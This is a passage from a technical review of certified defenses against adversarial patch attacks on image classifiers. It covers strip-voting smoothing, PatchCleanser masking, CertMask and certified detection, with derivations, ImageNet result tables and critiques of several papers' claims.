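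### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replaced noise with masking. Their method keeps one vertical strip of the image, $b$ pixels wide, hides the rest, and classifies what remains. It does this for each of the $w$ columns where a strip can start. Strips that run past the right edge continue at the left. Each strip's label counts as one vote, and the method outputs the label with the most votes.

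Suppose an $m$ by $m$ patch occupies columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A strip that starts at column $x$ covers columns $x$ to $x+b-1$, so it overlaps the patch exactly when

$$i-b+1\;\le\; x\;\le\; i+m-1 .$$

That gives $\Delta=m+b-1$ starting positions. All other strips contain only original pixels, and the classifier labels them as it did before the attack. As in Filtered-ViT's condition, each touched strip can reduce the winner's lead by two votes. If $n_c(x)$ is the number of votes for label $c$, the winner is safe when

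$$n_c(x) \;>\; \max_{c'\neq c} n_{c'}(x)+2\Delta .$$

For a 32 by 32 patch, strips 19 pixels wide and an image 224 pixels wide, $\Delta=32+19-1=50$. The attacker can affect 50 of the 224 votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 163. It needs fewer when the other votes are spread over many labels. For example, 130 votes are enough if the strongest rival has 29.

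The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it also holds against adaptive attacks. Even if the patch captures all of a ViT's attention within a strip, this changes only that strip's vote.

The condition holds whichever of the two images is the clean one. If a photograph reaches the system with a lead above $2\Delta$, the same photograph without the patch would have received the same label. An operator can check this for every image from the votes alone. The label may still be wrong, since the model can misclassify the clean photograph too.

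The lead determines the largest patch size that can be certified for an image, much as each image has a certified radius under randomized smoothing. With 19-pixel strips, a lead of 150 votes certifies the label against patches up to 56 pixels wide. The lead can't exceed 224, so no image can be certified against a patch wider than 93 pixels, or about 17% of the image's area.

Because the strips run from top to bottom, only the patch's width matters. The certificate for a 32 by 32 square, which covers 2% of the image, also holds for a full-height region 32 pixels wide, which covers 14%. A horizontal line one pixel high and 224 pixels long covers less than half a percent of the image, but it touches every strip and rules out any certificate. A second 32 by 32 patch could affect another 50 votes.

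Levine and Feizi had earlier tried showing the classifier a few separate pixels chosen at random. Scattered pixels are more likely to hit a patch than adjacent ones. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block does so 25% of the time. There are also far too many combinations of pixels to try them all. With strips, a CIFAR-10 image needs 32 forward passes, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for the random method, and the result is exact. Taking every strip instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%.

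That was nearly twice the figure for interval bounds, and clean accuracy was about 84%. Levine and Feizi also obtained the method's first ImageNet result, with 13.9% certified accuracy against 42 by 42 pixel patches and 44.6% clean accuracy. The method could therefore certify large images, but its classifier was bad at recognizing objects from strips. They also found that the certificate does not cover small perturbations of the whole image, because these change every strip. On CIFAR-10, such an attack did somewhat more damage to the smoothed model than to an undefended one.

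### Using a vision transformer as the voter

Salman and colleagues kept the voting procedure and the proof but replaced the convolutional network with a ViT. They started from trained ViTs and fine-tuned them for 30 epochs on images with all but one random 19-pixel strip hidden. The resulting system, Smoothed ViT, processes each strip as follows:

1. Set all pixels outside the strip to zero and convert the whole image into tokens with position embeddings.
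2. Drop every token whose square is completely hidden.
3. Run the remaining tokens through the transformer and record the label as one vote.

Dropping tokens greatly reduces computation and hardly affects accuracy, because the position embeddings still record where the remaining squares came from. A 19-pixel strip touches two columns of squares in most positions and three in the others, so 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain. Over all 224 strips, the network processes about 34 times as many tokens as in one ordinary forward pass, and the measured time for ViT-Base is 33 times that of the undefended model. A convolutional network has to process the hidden pixels too, so smoothing a ResNet-50 takes 224 times as long as running it undefended.

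The table gives results on ImageNet. The certified columns refer to one square patch covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels, and the times are for a batch of 1,024 images on an A100 GPU.

| Model | Strip width | Stride | Clean (%) | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, undefended | – | – | 81.8 | – | – | – | 0.95 |
| ViT-Base | 19 | 1 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
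| ViT-Base | 19 | 5 | 69.0 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 6.3 |
| ViT-Base | 19 | 10 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |
| ViT-Base | 37 | 1 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| ViT-Base | 37 | 10 | 72.6 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 30.8 | 5.9 |
| ViT-Small | 19 | 1 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | – | 76.1 | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |

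With 19-pixel strips and a stride of 1, ViT-Base has a clean accuracy of 69.3% and a certified accuracy of 38.3% against 2% patches. PatchGuard, an earlier certified defense that uses convolutional networks, reaches 26.0% at 2% but must be built for a specific patch size. The version built for 2% patches certifies no images at 3%, while Smoothed ViT's certified accuracy declines gradually as patches grow.

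Salman and colleagues attribute the improvement over ResNets to global attention, since a convolutional network has to process many blank pixels while it gradually combines information. ViT-Small's certified accuracy at 2% is 13 points higher than that of ResNet-50, which is similar in size.

Part of that gap comes from the training. When Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on strips 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, about 6 points below ViT-Small's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) later smoothed several networks with their own training recipe in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*. With 37-pixel strips, a convolutional ResNeXt-101 had a certified accuracy of 36.7% for 2% patches, ahead of an ordinary ViT-Base of about the same size, which had 31.9%. ViTs make smoothing faster, but their advantage in accuracy seems to depend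 on how both networks are trained.

Square blocks are an alternative to strips. A block of 75 by 75 pixels shows the classifier more of the image than a 19-pixel strip, and a 32 by 32 patch can affect about the same share of the votes, 22%. Yet Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy with blocks was up to 5 points lower on ViT-Base. A full-height strip may be more informative because it is more likely to cross the object. There are also 50,176 possible blocks, compared with 224 strips.

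### Fewer strips and the effect of the stride

Even with token dropping, 31.5 seconds is much longer than 0.95 seconds. Smoothed ViT can reduce this time by using only every $s$-th strip, where $s$ is the stride. With a stride of 10, about 22 strips vote instead of 224, and the time falls to 3.2 seconds. Clean accuracy drops by one point, to 68.3%, and certified accuracy at 2% drops from 38.3% to 36.9%.

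The table also shows 36.9% for patches half that size. The reason is that a patch can only reach a whole number of strips. It overlaps $m+b-1$ consecutive starting positions, and if the strips are evenly spaced, at most

$$\Delta_s=\left\lceil\frac{m+b-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

of those positions belong to strips that vote. A 1% patch is 23 pixels wide and overlaps 41 positions, while a 2% patch is 32 pixels wide and overlaps 50. Divided by 10 and rounded up, both give 5 strips. The winner needs a lead of more than 10 votes in either case, so exactly the same images have certificates. A 3% patch, 39 pixels wide, overlaps 57 positions and reaches 6 strips. (The formula printed in Salman's appendix leaves out the strip width. It would make the results equal at 2% and 3% instead, which contradicts the measurements.)

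Rounding also explains why a stride of 10 lowers certified accuracy by 6.9 points against a 1% patch but only 1.4 points against a 2% patch. With all 224 strips, the winning class needs a lead of 37% of the votes against the 1% patch and 45% against the 2% patch. With a stride of 10, it needs about 45% against both.

Rounding up also adds nothing to the strip count for a 2% patch, because 50 is an exact multiple of 10. A patch one pixel wider would overlap 51 positions and reach 6 strips, as a 3% patch does, and certified accuracy would fall from 36.9% to 31.4%. Anyone who deploys the system with a stride should check how close the expected patch size is to one that would reach another strip.

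The formula also assumes that the strips are evenly spaced, but the image width of 224 pixels is not a multiple of the 10-pixel stride. Strips wrap around the edge, so if they start at columns 0, 10 and so on up to 220, the last one starts only four columns before the first. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge would then touch six strips, and a certificate based on five would be invalid. Leaving out the strip at column 220 solves the problem, as does using a stride that divides the width evenly, such as 8.

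### How much accuracy smoothing costs

Salman and colleagues present Smoothed ViT as a certified defense that does not substantially reduce clean accuracy. With 37-pixel strips, ViT-Base classifies 73.2% of clean images correctly, which they note is only 3 points below an undefended ResNet-50. But a developer who already uses ViT-Base would start from 81.8%, so smoothing lowers accuracy by 8.6 points with 37-pixel strips and by 12.5 points with 19-pixel strips. The 37-pixel strips raise the share of misclassified images from 18.2% to 26.8%, an increase of almost half.

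Smaller models lose more accuracy. With 19-pixel strips, clean accuracy falls by 16.2 points for ViT-Small, 19.8 for ViT-Tiny (5 million parameters) and 24.7 for ResNet-50. The claim therefore has some basis as a comparison with earlier certified defenses, which had clean accuracies of 55% or less on ImageNet, but it doesn't hold when a defended model is compared with the same model undefended.

The slowdown depends on which undefended model is the baseline. With a stride of 10, smoothed ViT-Base takes nearly five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50 but only 3.3 times as long as an undefended ViT-Base. The model with the highest clean accuracy, 73.2%, is much slower, taking 58.7 seconds, or about 62 times as long as the undefended ViT. The version with 37-pixel strips and a stride of 10 looks like the best compromise. It has a clean accuracy of 72.6% and a certified accuracy of 36.1%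 against patches covering 2% of the image, and it takes about six times as long as the undefended model.

Wider strips improve clean accuracy because each vote draws on more of the object, but they also let the patch affect more votes. Going from 19 to 37 pixels raises $\Delta$ from 50 to 68, so the winner needs a lead above 136 instead of 100. On ImageNet, the more accurate votes almost exactly offset this, and certified accuracy at 2% stays at about 38%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls steeply as strips get wider, and the best width is 4 of 32 pixels. A developer therefore can't assume that the ImageNet setting will suit other data.

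Training takes a modest amount of compute. Salman's largest network, a convolutional one with 126 million parameters, took about two days to train on a single V100 GPU, and the smallest took a few hours. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't require developers to generate attacks. It does keep using extra compute at inference, because every image needs the full set of votes whether or not anyone has attacked it.

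### Training the voters to fill in the missing image

The certificate can only improve if more strips receive the right label, and much of the later work has concentrated on that. Chen and colleagues built ECViT, short for Efficient Certifiable ViT, on the idea that a network will classify a strip better if it has learned to infer what surrounds it. Their training has three stages, each of which hides more of the image:

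1. The network sees 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It sees 30% and reconstructs 60%.
3. It sees a single strip of width $b$ and reconstructs 30%.

The network learns to predict compact codes from a separately trained image autoencoder, instead of raw pixels, while also learning the class labels. It is then fine-tuned on strips. The whole process takes 120 epochs on ImageNet, four times as many as Smoothed ViT.

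ECViT also divides the image into adjacent strips and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own strip, so one forward pass can produce several votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that this reduces the number of passes from $w$ to $b$, or from 224 to 37 for the wider strips. The certificate depends on this isolation, because if tokens could attend across strips, a patch could affect more than the $m+b-1$ votes assumed in the proof.

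| ImageNet, ViT-Base size | Strip width | Stride | Clean (%) | Certified, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT | 37 | 1 | 73.2 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary ViT in Chen's tests | 37 | 1 | 74.7 | 31.9 |
| ECViT, first stage only | 37 | 1 | 78.0 | 38.8 |
| ECViT, all three stages | 37 | 1 | 78.6 | 41.7 |

Chen and colleagues gained almost 10 points of certified accuracy over their own baseline. Most of that comes with the first training stage and the fine-tuning that follows it, and the other two stages add about 3 points. The gain over Smoothed ViT is only 3.5 points, because Chen's ordinary ViT did much worse than Salman's with the same strip width. The improvement in clean accuracy is more convincing because it appears against both baselines. ECViT's clean accuracy of 78.6% is about 3 points below what Salman and colleagues report for an undefended ViT-Base.

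ECViT took 40.5 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 136.8 seconds for the ordinary ViT in the same tests. These times include preparing the images, but the times for Smoothed ViT don't, so we can't use them to tell whether ECViT or Smoothed ViT is faster.

Chen and colleagues also tested larger patches. ECViT still had a certified accuracy of about 17% when the patch covered 10% of the image. A patch of that size is 71 pixels wide and can change 107 of the 224 votes with 37-pixel strips, so certification requires the winning label to lead by more than 214 votes. For about one ImageNet photograph in six, nearly all the strips therefore agree on the right label. Presumably the object fills the frame in these photographs, or the background is enough to identify it.

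### Starting from a masked autoencoder

Another way to get better voters is to choose a more suitable pre-trained model. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie kept Salman's procedure and fine-tuning recipe but started from a masked autoencoder (MAE), the type of model that ViTGuard uses to fill in missing squares. An MAE has already learned to work with mostly hidden images, which is also the aim of Chen's three stages. *ViP* also covers certified detection, where the system may raise an alarm instead of returning the right label, but the figures here are for certified recovery, as before.

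| Starting model | Strip width | Stride | Clean (%) | Certified, 32 × 32 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, as in Smoothed ViT | 19 | 1 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| MAE-Base | 19 | 1 | 70.4 | 40.3 |
| MAE-Base, 60 epochs | 19 | 1 | 70.8 | 41.4 |
| DeiT-Base, as in Smoothed ViT | 37 | 1 | 73.2 | 38.2 |
| MAE-Base | 37 | 1 | 75.8 | 40.4 |
| MAE-Base | 19 | 5 | 70.1 | 39.6 |
| MAE-Large | 19 | 5 | 74.1 | 45.4 |

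The new starting point adds about 2 points of certified accuracy. This comparison is cleaner than ECViT's because the network size, number of epochs and strips are the same. Doubling the fine-tuning to 60 epochs adds another point, so the published 30-epoch figures are probably below the best the method can do.

Model size matters more. At a stride of 5, the larger MAE raises clean accuracy by 4.0 points and certified accuracy by 5.8 points, to 45.4%, the highest certified accuracy at this patch size among the strip-voting results given here. The larger network needs more computation for every vote, and Li and colleagues don't report inference times for certified recovery.

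Better pre-training improves the defended and undefended models by similar amounts, however, so the accuracy lost to smoothing has changed little. Without the defense, MAE-Base has a clean accuracy of 83.7%. Smoothing lowers this by 13.3 points with 19-pixel strips and 7.9 points with 37-pixel strips, compared with 12.5 and 8.6 points for Smoothed ViT.

All the strip-voting systems are handicapped by basing each vote on only 8 to 17% of the image. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified patch defenses into derandomized smoothing and pixel masking. Pixel masking, which PatchCleanser uses, hides only a small region at a time and leaves the rest of the image available to the classifier.

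## PatchCleanser and its successors: certification by masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides one region of the image at a time, large enough to contain the whole patch, rather than showing the classifier one strip at a time. It is designed for any image classifier and needs no access to the model's internals. Since the defender doesn't know where the patch is, PatchCleanser tries masks in many places. At least one mask covers the whole patch, and the hard part is finding out which one.

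### A set of masks that covers every position

A mask set covers the threat model if, for every position the attacker can choose, at least one mask hides the whole patch. A 32 by 32 pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions, so Xiang and colleagues use fewer, larger masks instead of one for each position.

Let the patch be $m$ pixels wide and the masks $q$ pixels wide, with neighboring masks starting $s$ pixels apart. A mask that starts at column $i$ hides the full width of every patch that starts between columns $i$ and $i+q-m$. The next mask starts at column $i+s$, so there is no gap as long as

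$$s \le q-m+1 .$$

To cover an image $w$ pixels wide with $n$ masks in each direction, PatchCleanser sets

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{w-m+1}{n}\right\rceil, \qquad q=m+s-1 .$$

For a 32-pixel patch, a 224-pixel image and $n=6$, the stride is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, so the last one ends at the edge of the image. Using the same six starting points for the rows gives 36 square masks, each hiding 8% of the image. For about 95% of patch positions, exactly one mask hides the whole patch.

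### Two rounds of masking

Given an unattacked photograph of a dog, PatchCleanser applies each of the 36 masks in turn and runs the classifier on each masked copy. The dog is usually still recognizable with 8% of the picture missing, so all 36 predictions agree and PatchCleanser returns "dog" after one round.

Suppose an attacker adds a 32 by 32 patch that makes the classifier predict "cat". The patch's top left corner is at column 100 and row 40. Only the mask that starts at column 99 and row 33 hides the whole patch, and with that mask the classifier predicts "dog". The next mask to the left leaves two columns of the patch visible, and the classifier predicts "fox". It predicts "cat" for the other 34 masked copies. The majority prediction is wrong, and using the minority predictions instead would still leave a choice between "dog" and "fox".

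PatchCleanser resolves this with a second round. For each mask whose label differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn and runs the classifier again. With the "fox" mask in place, one of the added masks hides the patch completely and the answer changes to "dog". The predictions disagree, so PatchCleanser discards "fox". With the "dog" mask in place, the mask already covers the patch and the added masks hide only original pixels. All 36 answers are "dog", so PatchCleanser returns that label.

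If no differing label survives the second round of masking, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. This happens mostly with clean images, where masking a dog's head, for example, may produce a different label that changes again when another mask is added.

### Why the certificate holds

Let $x_{ij}$ be the clean image with masks $i$ and $j$ applied. The two may be the same mask, in which case they hide only one region. PatchCleanser certifies an image with true label $y$ if

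$$f(x_{ij})=y \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

No allowed patch can then change the final answer. To see why, let $x'$ be the attacked image and $c$ a mask that hides the patch. Once mask $c$ is in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so $f(x'_{cj})=f(x_{cj})=y$ for every $j$. The algorithm can end in three ways:

1. All predictions in the first round agree. The prediction with mask $c$ is $y$, so the agreed label is $y$.
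2. PatchCleanser returns the label of a differing mask $d$, because all its predictions in the second round agree. One of those predictions uses masks $d$ and $c$ together and is therefore $y$, so the returned label is $y$.
3. PatchCleanser returns the majority label, because it has discarded every differing mask. If the majority were wrong, mask $c$ would be one of the differing masks. All its predictions in the second round would be $y$, and PatchCleanser would already have returned $y$. The majority must therefore be right.

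The argument works for any network and any patch content, so it covers attackers who know the whole defense.

Certified accuracy is the share of labeled test images that pass this check. As with strip voting, an operator can also check an incoming image without knowing its true label, by testing whether the model predicts the same label under every pair of masks. But a patch that has any effect will usually break this agreement. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder case of certifying images that already contain a patch.

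### How many forward passes the masks require

An image on which all masks agree takes 36 forward passes. Each differing mask adds up to 36 more, so the attacked dog takes between 72 and 108, depending on whether PatchCleanser examines "dog" or "fox" first. With 35 differing masks the total would reach 1,296. But the order of two masks makes no difference, so a system that stores its results never needs more than

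$$36+\frac{36\cdot 35}{2}=666$$

passes, for 36 single masks and 630 pairs. Certifying a test image requires all 666 unless an error turns up earlier.

On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, an undefended ViT took 16.7 ms per image and PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672 ms, about 40 times as long. Fewer masks make it faster but less accurate. With only 4 masks, the time falls to 79 ms and certified accuracy falls from 62.2% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy drops by only about one point. Each of the 4 masks has to be 128 pixels wide, and a pair can hide up to 63% of the image, compared with 16% for a pair from the set of 36. (PatchCURE, a later defense, offers a wider choice between accuracy and speed.)

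These times are for clean images. An attacker can make PatchCleanser slower by causing disagreement in the first round, even on images where the final label is safe. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant called challenger masking that limits this slowdown. It takes two masks that lead to different labels, the current candidate and a challenger, and applies both at once. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the candidate; otherwise the candidate stays. The other mask is discarded, and the process repeats until only one label remains. On a certified image, a mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because adding any other mask to it still gives the right label. The variant takes at most 71 passes and has the same certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy is somewhat lower because a wrong label has to pass fewer tests.

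### Accuracy on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a ResNet, a ViT-B/16 and ResMLP, a network with neither convolutions nor attention. The defended clean accuracy in the table is for masks designed for 2% patches, and it differs by at most 0.2 points at the other two patch sizes.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
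|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

PatchCleanser lowers the ViT's clean accuracy by less than one point, whereas strip voting lowered ViT-Base's by at least 8.6. Certified accuracy against 2% patches is 62.1%, compared with about 38% for Smoothed ViT. Part of that difference comes from the model, because the undefended ViT was 3 points more accurate than Salman's. Most of it must come from the method, since each prediction uses at least 84% of the image instead of a strip.

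The ViT also gains more from masking than the other networks. Its lead over the ResNet grows from 2.5 points in undefended accuracy to 9 points in certified accuracy against a 2% patch. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to ViTs' ability to cope with missing regions, which earlier work had found. They gave their models extra training on images with two randomly placed 128 by 128 masks, which helped the ResNet much more than the ViT. Without this training, certified accuracy was 41.6% for the ResNet and 59.4% for the ViT. A developer can therefore apply PatchCleanser to an existing ImageNet ViT without retraining it and lose little certified accuracy. However, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the extra training raised the ViT's certified accuracy from 18.4% to 71.7%.

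A 32 by 32 patch can completely hide a small object, and no defense can then recover the label from the object itself. Certified accuracy also varies widely across classes. It is 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs but 4% for screens and for the Appenzeller, a dog breed that resembles several others.

Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimized against the undefended ViT. PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2% under a 100-step attack at one position and 69.9% under a 200-step attack that tried ten positions. Its certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%, so its worst-case accuracy lies between 63.6% and 69.9%, a narrow range given that the attack ignored the defense.

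### Choosing the size, shape and number of patches

The developer has to choose a maximum patch size before building the masks. Certified accuracy falls for larger patches, to 46.1% at 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112 by 112 pixels, which is a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy is still above 80% at the larger of these sizes.

Overestimating the patch size is safe, since a mask that hides a large patch also hides a smaller one in the same place. If the developer prepares for 64 by 64 patches and the attacker uses 32 by 32, clean accuracy hardly changes and 46.1% of images are certified, compared with 62.1% when the masks are designed for 32 by 32. Underestimating the size invalidates the proof, because the 36 masks designed for 32-pixel patches leave no margin. A 33-pixel patch starting at column 32 extends one pixel past the mask on its left and begins one pixel before the mask on its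 right, so no mask hides it completely, though a single visible column may do little harm in practice. Strip voting degrades more gradually because it isn't built for one patch size.

Masks can handle shapes that defeat strips, such as a line across the whole image. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the pixels. They showed that each of these thousands of shapes fits inside one of six, ranging from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, and built masks for those six. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a square covering 1% of the pixels.

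Defending against two patches requires applying two masks at once in the first round and four at once for certification. Certified accuracy on 500 images was 45.8% against two 1% square patches and 63.2% against one 2% square patch. The computation grows quickly. With 36 masks for each patch, the first round would take 666 passes and certification 66,711. These guarantees do not cover attacks with many separate regions, such as DorPatch.

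The proof also assumes that each image has one correct label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defenses such as PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

### CertMask and the missing second round

PatchCleanser needs its second round of masking to identify which mask has hidden the patch. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying it by counting votes after only one round.

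Their coverage condition starts from the center of the patch. In one dimension, a mask from $a$ to $a+q$ hides a patch with center $C$ and width $m$ exactly when

$$a+\tfrac{m}{2}\;\le\; C\;\le\; a+q-\tfrac{m}{2} .$$

Each mask therefore covers patch centers over a distance of $q-m$. CertMask overlays several shifted grids of masks so that each center falls within the range of $k$ masks. The main tests use $k=6$, with three masks overlapping horizontally and two vertically.

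If all masked copies receive the same label, CertMask returns it. If they don't, it returns a label that has exactly $k$ votes, because the $k$ copies without the patch should agree on the right answer. If there is no such label, it returns the most common one.

With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the reported certified accuracy is 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches of 1%, 2% and 3%, which is 11 to 15 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The reported clean accuracy is 84.5% at the 2% setting, slightly above PatchCleanser's 83.9%.

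But CertMask's voting rule can fail even on images that the model classifies correctly under every mask. Suppose the model predicts "dog", the correct label, under the six masks that hide the patch and under a seventh that hides nearly all of it, but predicts "cat" under every other mask. "Dog" has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and CertMask returns "cat". Neighboring masks are only a few pixels apart, so this could easily happen by accident, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to cause it. The paper's four theorems deal with coverage and the number of masks, and none of them proves that the vote returns the right label.

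Counting the votes differently wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one photograph shows two dogs and another shows two cats against the same background, with each animal small enough for one patch to replace it. A single mask always leaves one animal visible, so a good classifier labels both photographs correctly under every mask. An attacker can turn one of the dogs into a cat, or one of the cats into a dog, and both attacks can produce the same picture. Whatever label the defense returns will be wrong for at least one of the originals. Correct predictions under each mask alone are therefore not enough to guarantee recovery. PatchCleanser would certify neither photograph, because two masks can hide both animals.

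CertMask's published figures probably measure this weaker property. Lyu and colleagues found that repeating the same grid of masks six times gave the same certified accuracy as using it once, 78.6% for 3% patches. This is expected if an image counted as certified whenever the model was right under each mask alone. The results are also close to the 74.3% for 2% patches that Xiang and colleagues obtained with a ViT for a defense that only has to detect attacks. If so, the comparison with PatchCleanser sets a weaker guarantee against a stronger one.

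The claim of greater speed has a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues argue that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks in CertMask and with its square in PatchCleanser. They report no running times, and CertMask needs many more masks. For 2% patches they use 48-pixel masks, and their formula gives

$$\left\lceil\frac{3\cdot 224}{48-32}\right\rceil\cdot\left\lceil\frac{2\cdot 224}{48-32}\right\rceil = 42\cdot 28 = 1{,}176 .$$

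CertMask would therefore run the classifier 1,176 times on every image, while PatchCleanser needs 36 passes for most clean images and at most 666. With 120-pixel masks, CertMask would need about 50 passes, but its certified accuracy was then about 62%, close to PatchCleanser's.

The mask set isn't minimal either, despite the paper's claim of optimal coverage. To hide a 32-pixel patch once with 48-pixel masks, the formula requires 14 masks in each direction, while PatchCleanser's construction needs 12 because it doesn't cover patches that extend past the image's edge. PatchCleanser's masks are also fixed, although Lyu and colleagues credit part of their gain to avoiding its random masking.

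### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

The picture of one dog and one cat is easier to handle if the system is allowed not to answer, as it is in certified detection. Certified recovery guarantees the right label despite the patch, whereas certified detection guarantees only that the attack either fails to change the label or triggers an alarm. A single round of masking is enough for detection.

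*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) is a certified detector for ViTs that masks tokens instead of pixels. A 32 by 32 patch touches at most 3 by 3 tokens. For each of the $(14-3+1)^2=144$ possible blocks of that size, PatchCensor computes a label while preventing the network from attending to the block. It then compares these labels with the one from an ordinary forward pass. If all 145 agree, it accepts the label, and otherwise it raises an alarm. The ViT needs no retraining.

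The proof assumes that all 145 predictions agree on the clean image. After an attack, at least one block hides the patch, so the prediction made with that block stays the same. If the attacker changes the ordinary prediction, the two disagree and PatchCensor raises an alarm.

An accepted label can still be wrong if the clean image had no certificate. For this to happen, the model must make the same mistake on the clean image when a mask covers the patch's location. An attacker can look for a location where the model errs this way, so Huang and colleagues understate the attacker's role when they regard such errors as weaknesses of the model that the attacker doesn't influence.

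For 2% patches on ImageNet, the paper gives PatchCensor's certified accuracy as 67.1% in the text and 69.4% in a table. Li and colleagues list 67.2% for an earlier version called PatchVeto, which supports the lower figure. Their system, ViP, applies the same kind of masking to a masked autoencoder, again without further training. The rows below aren't a ranking, because PatchCleanser's guarantee is stronger, but they show how much easier detection is than recovery when patches are large.

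| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 32 × 32 patch | 64 × 64 | 112 × 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, recovery | 62.1 | 46.1 | 20.5 |
| PatchVeto, detection | 67.2 | 56.4 | 37.1 |
| ViP, detection with square masks | 74.6 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| ViP, detection with full-height bands | 70.6 | 61.6 | 46.7 |

Recovery requires the model to classify an image correctly with two regions masked, and detection with only one, so the gap between them widens as the masks grow. The bands in the last row hide full columns of tokens, which reduces the number of masks from 144 to 12 for a 32-pixel patch but lowers certified accuracy by 4 points. For patches of up to 17 pixels, Li and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds per image with bands and 0.92 seconds with squares.

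ViP can also detect two patches at once. If opposite edges of the image count as connected, a window 7 tokens wider than the block of tokens one patch touches always contains both patches. For patches that touch up to 3 by 3 tokens, the window measures 10 by 10 tokens and hides half of the image, and certified accuracy is 33.3%. PatchCleanser does better, with 45.8% for two 1% patches, even though recovery is harder than detection, because it places two small masks separately instead of one large window. This requires far more forward passes.

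### What an alarm costs

Clean accuracy for both detectors is the accuracy of the underlying ViT, ignoring alarms. ViP's clean accuracy is 83.7%, and its certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch is 74.6%, so about 9% of clean images are labeled correctly but still raise an alarm. Misclassified images can also raise alarms, which could bring the total to as much as 25%. If one image in 10,000 contained a patch, at most about one alarm in a thousand would be due to an attack.

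Small objects cause more false alarms. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 20 pixels across, padded them back to full size and retrained the models. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, while that of strip voting with a ResNet fell from 51.9% to 1.0%. Detection works better than voting on small objects, but the figures also imply that the share of clean images on which PatchCensor raised an alarm rose from 11% to 33%. In both cases, more than 99% of the labels it accepted were correct.

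A fair comparison between detection and recovery has to count false alarms as errors. Xiang and colleagues made such a comparison between PatchCleanser and Minority Reports, a 2020 detection method that can tolerate some disagreement among masked predictions to raise fewer alarms. Both methods used the same ViT and the same masks. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%. Minority Reports reached its maximum certified accuracy of 74.3% only at a lower clean accuracy. Much of detection's apparent advantage therefore depends on having another way to handle the images it rejects.

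As with ViTGuard, an attacker can deliberately cause alarms. On any image that PatchCensor certifies, a patch that fools the undefended ViT must raise an alarm, because the proof rules out a wrong label without one. Lovisotto's attacks showed that such patches are easy to make, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. A photo service could send the rejected images to a person, but a fully autonomous car, the example Xiang and colleagues give, has no driver to take over. In that case, a sticker that makes the system refuse to answer may be as useful to the attacker as one that produces a wrong label.

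## DorPatch: attacks outside the certified threat model

A certificate from PatchCleanser or a smoothed ViT is a conditional statement. It guarantees the right label only under these conditions:

1. The attacker changes one contiguous region of the image.
2. The region fits within a maximum size and shape that the defender fixed in advance.
3. The model labels the clean image correctly, with enough agreement among the votes or masked copies to pass the certification check.

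Xiang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The third condition excludes many ordinary photographs. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 62.1%, so the other 37.9% of ImageNet test images have no guarantee even against a patch that meets the first two conditions.

### An attack in scattered pieces

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that breaks the first condition. It spreads the altered pixels over the image in many small pieces, and the pattern still produces the wrong label when a mask hides part of it. He and colleagues point out that PatchCleanser's masks must hide the whole patch but leave the object recognizable. No mask can do both when the pieces lie all over the image. The attacker needs the classifier's weights but not the defense's settings.

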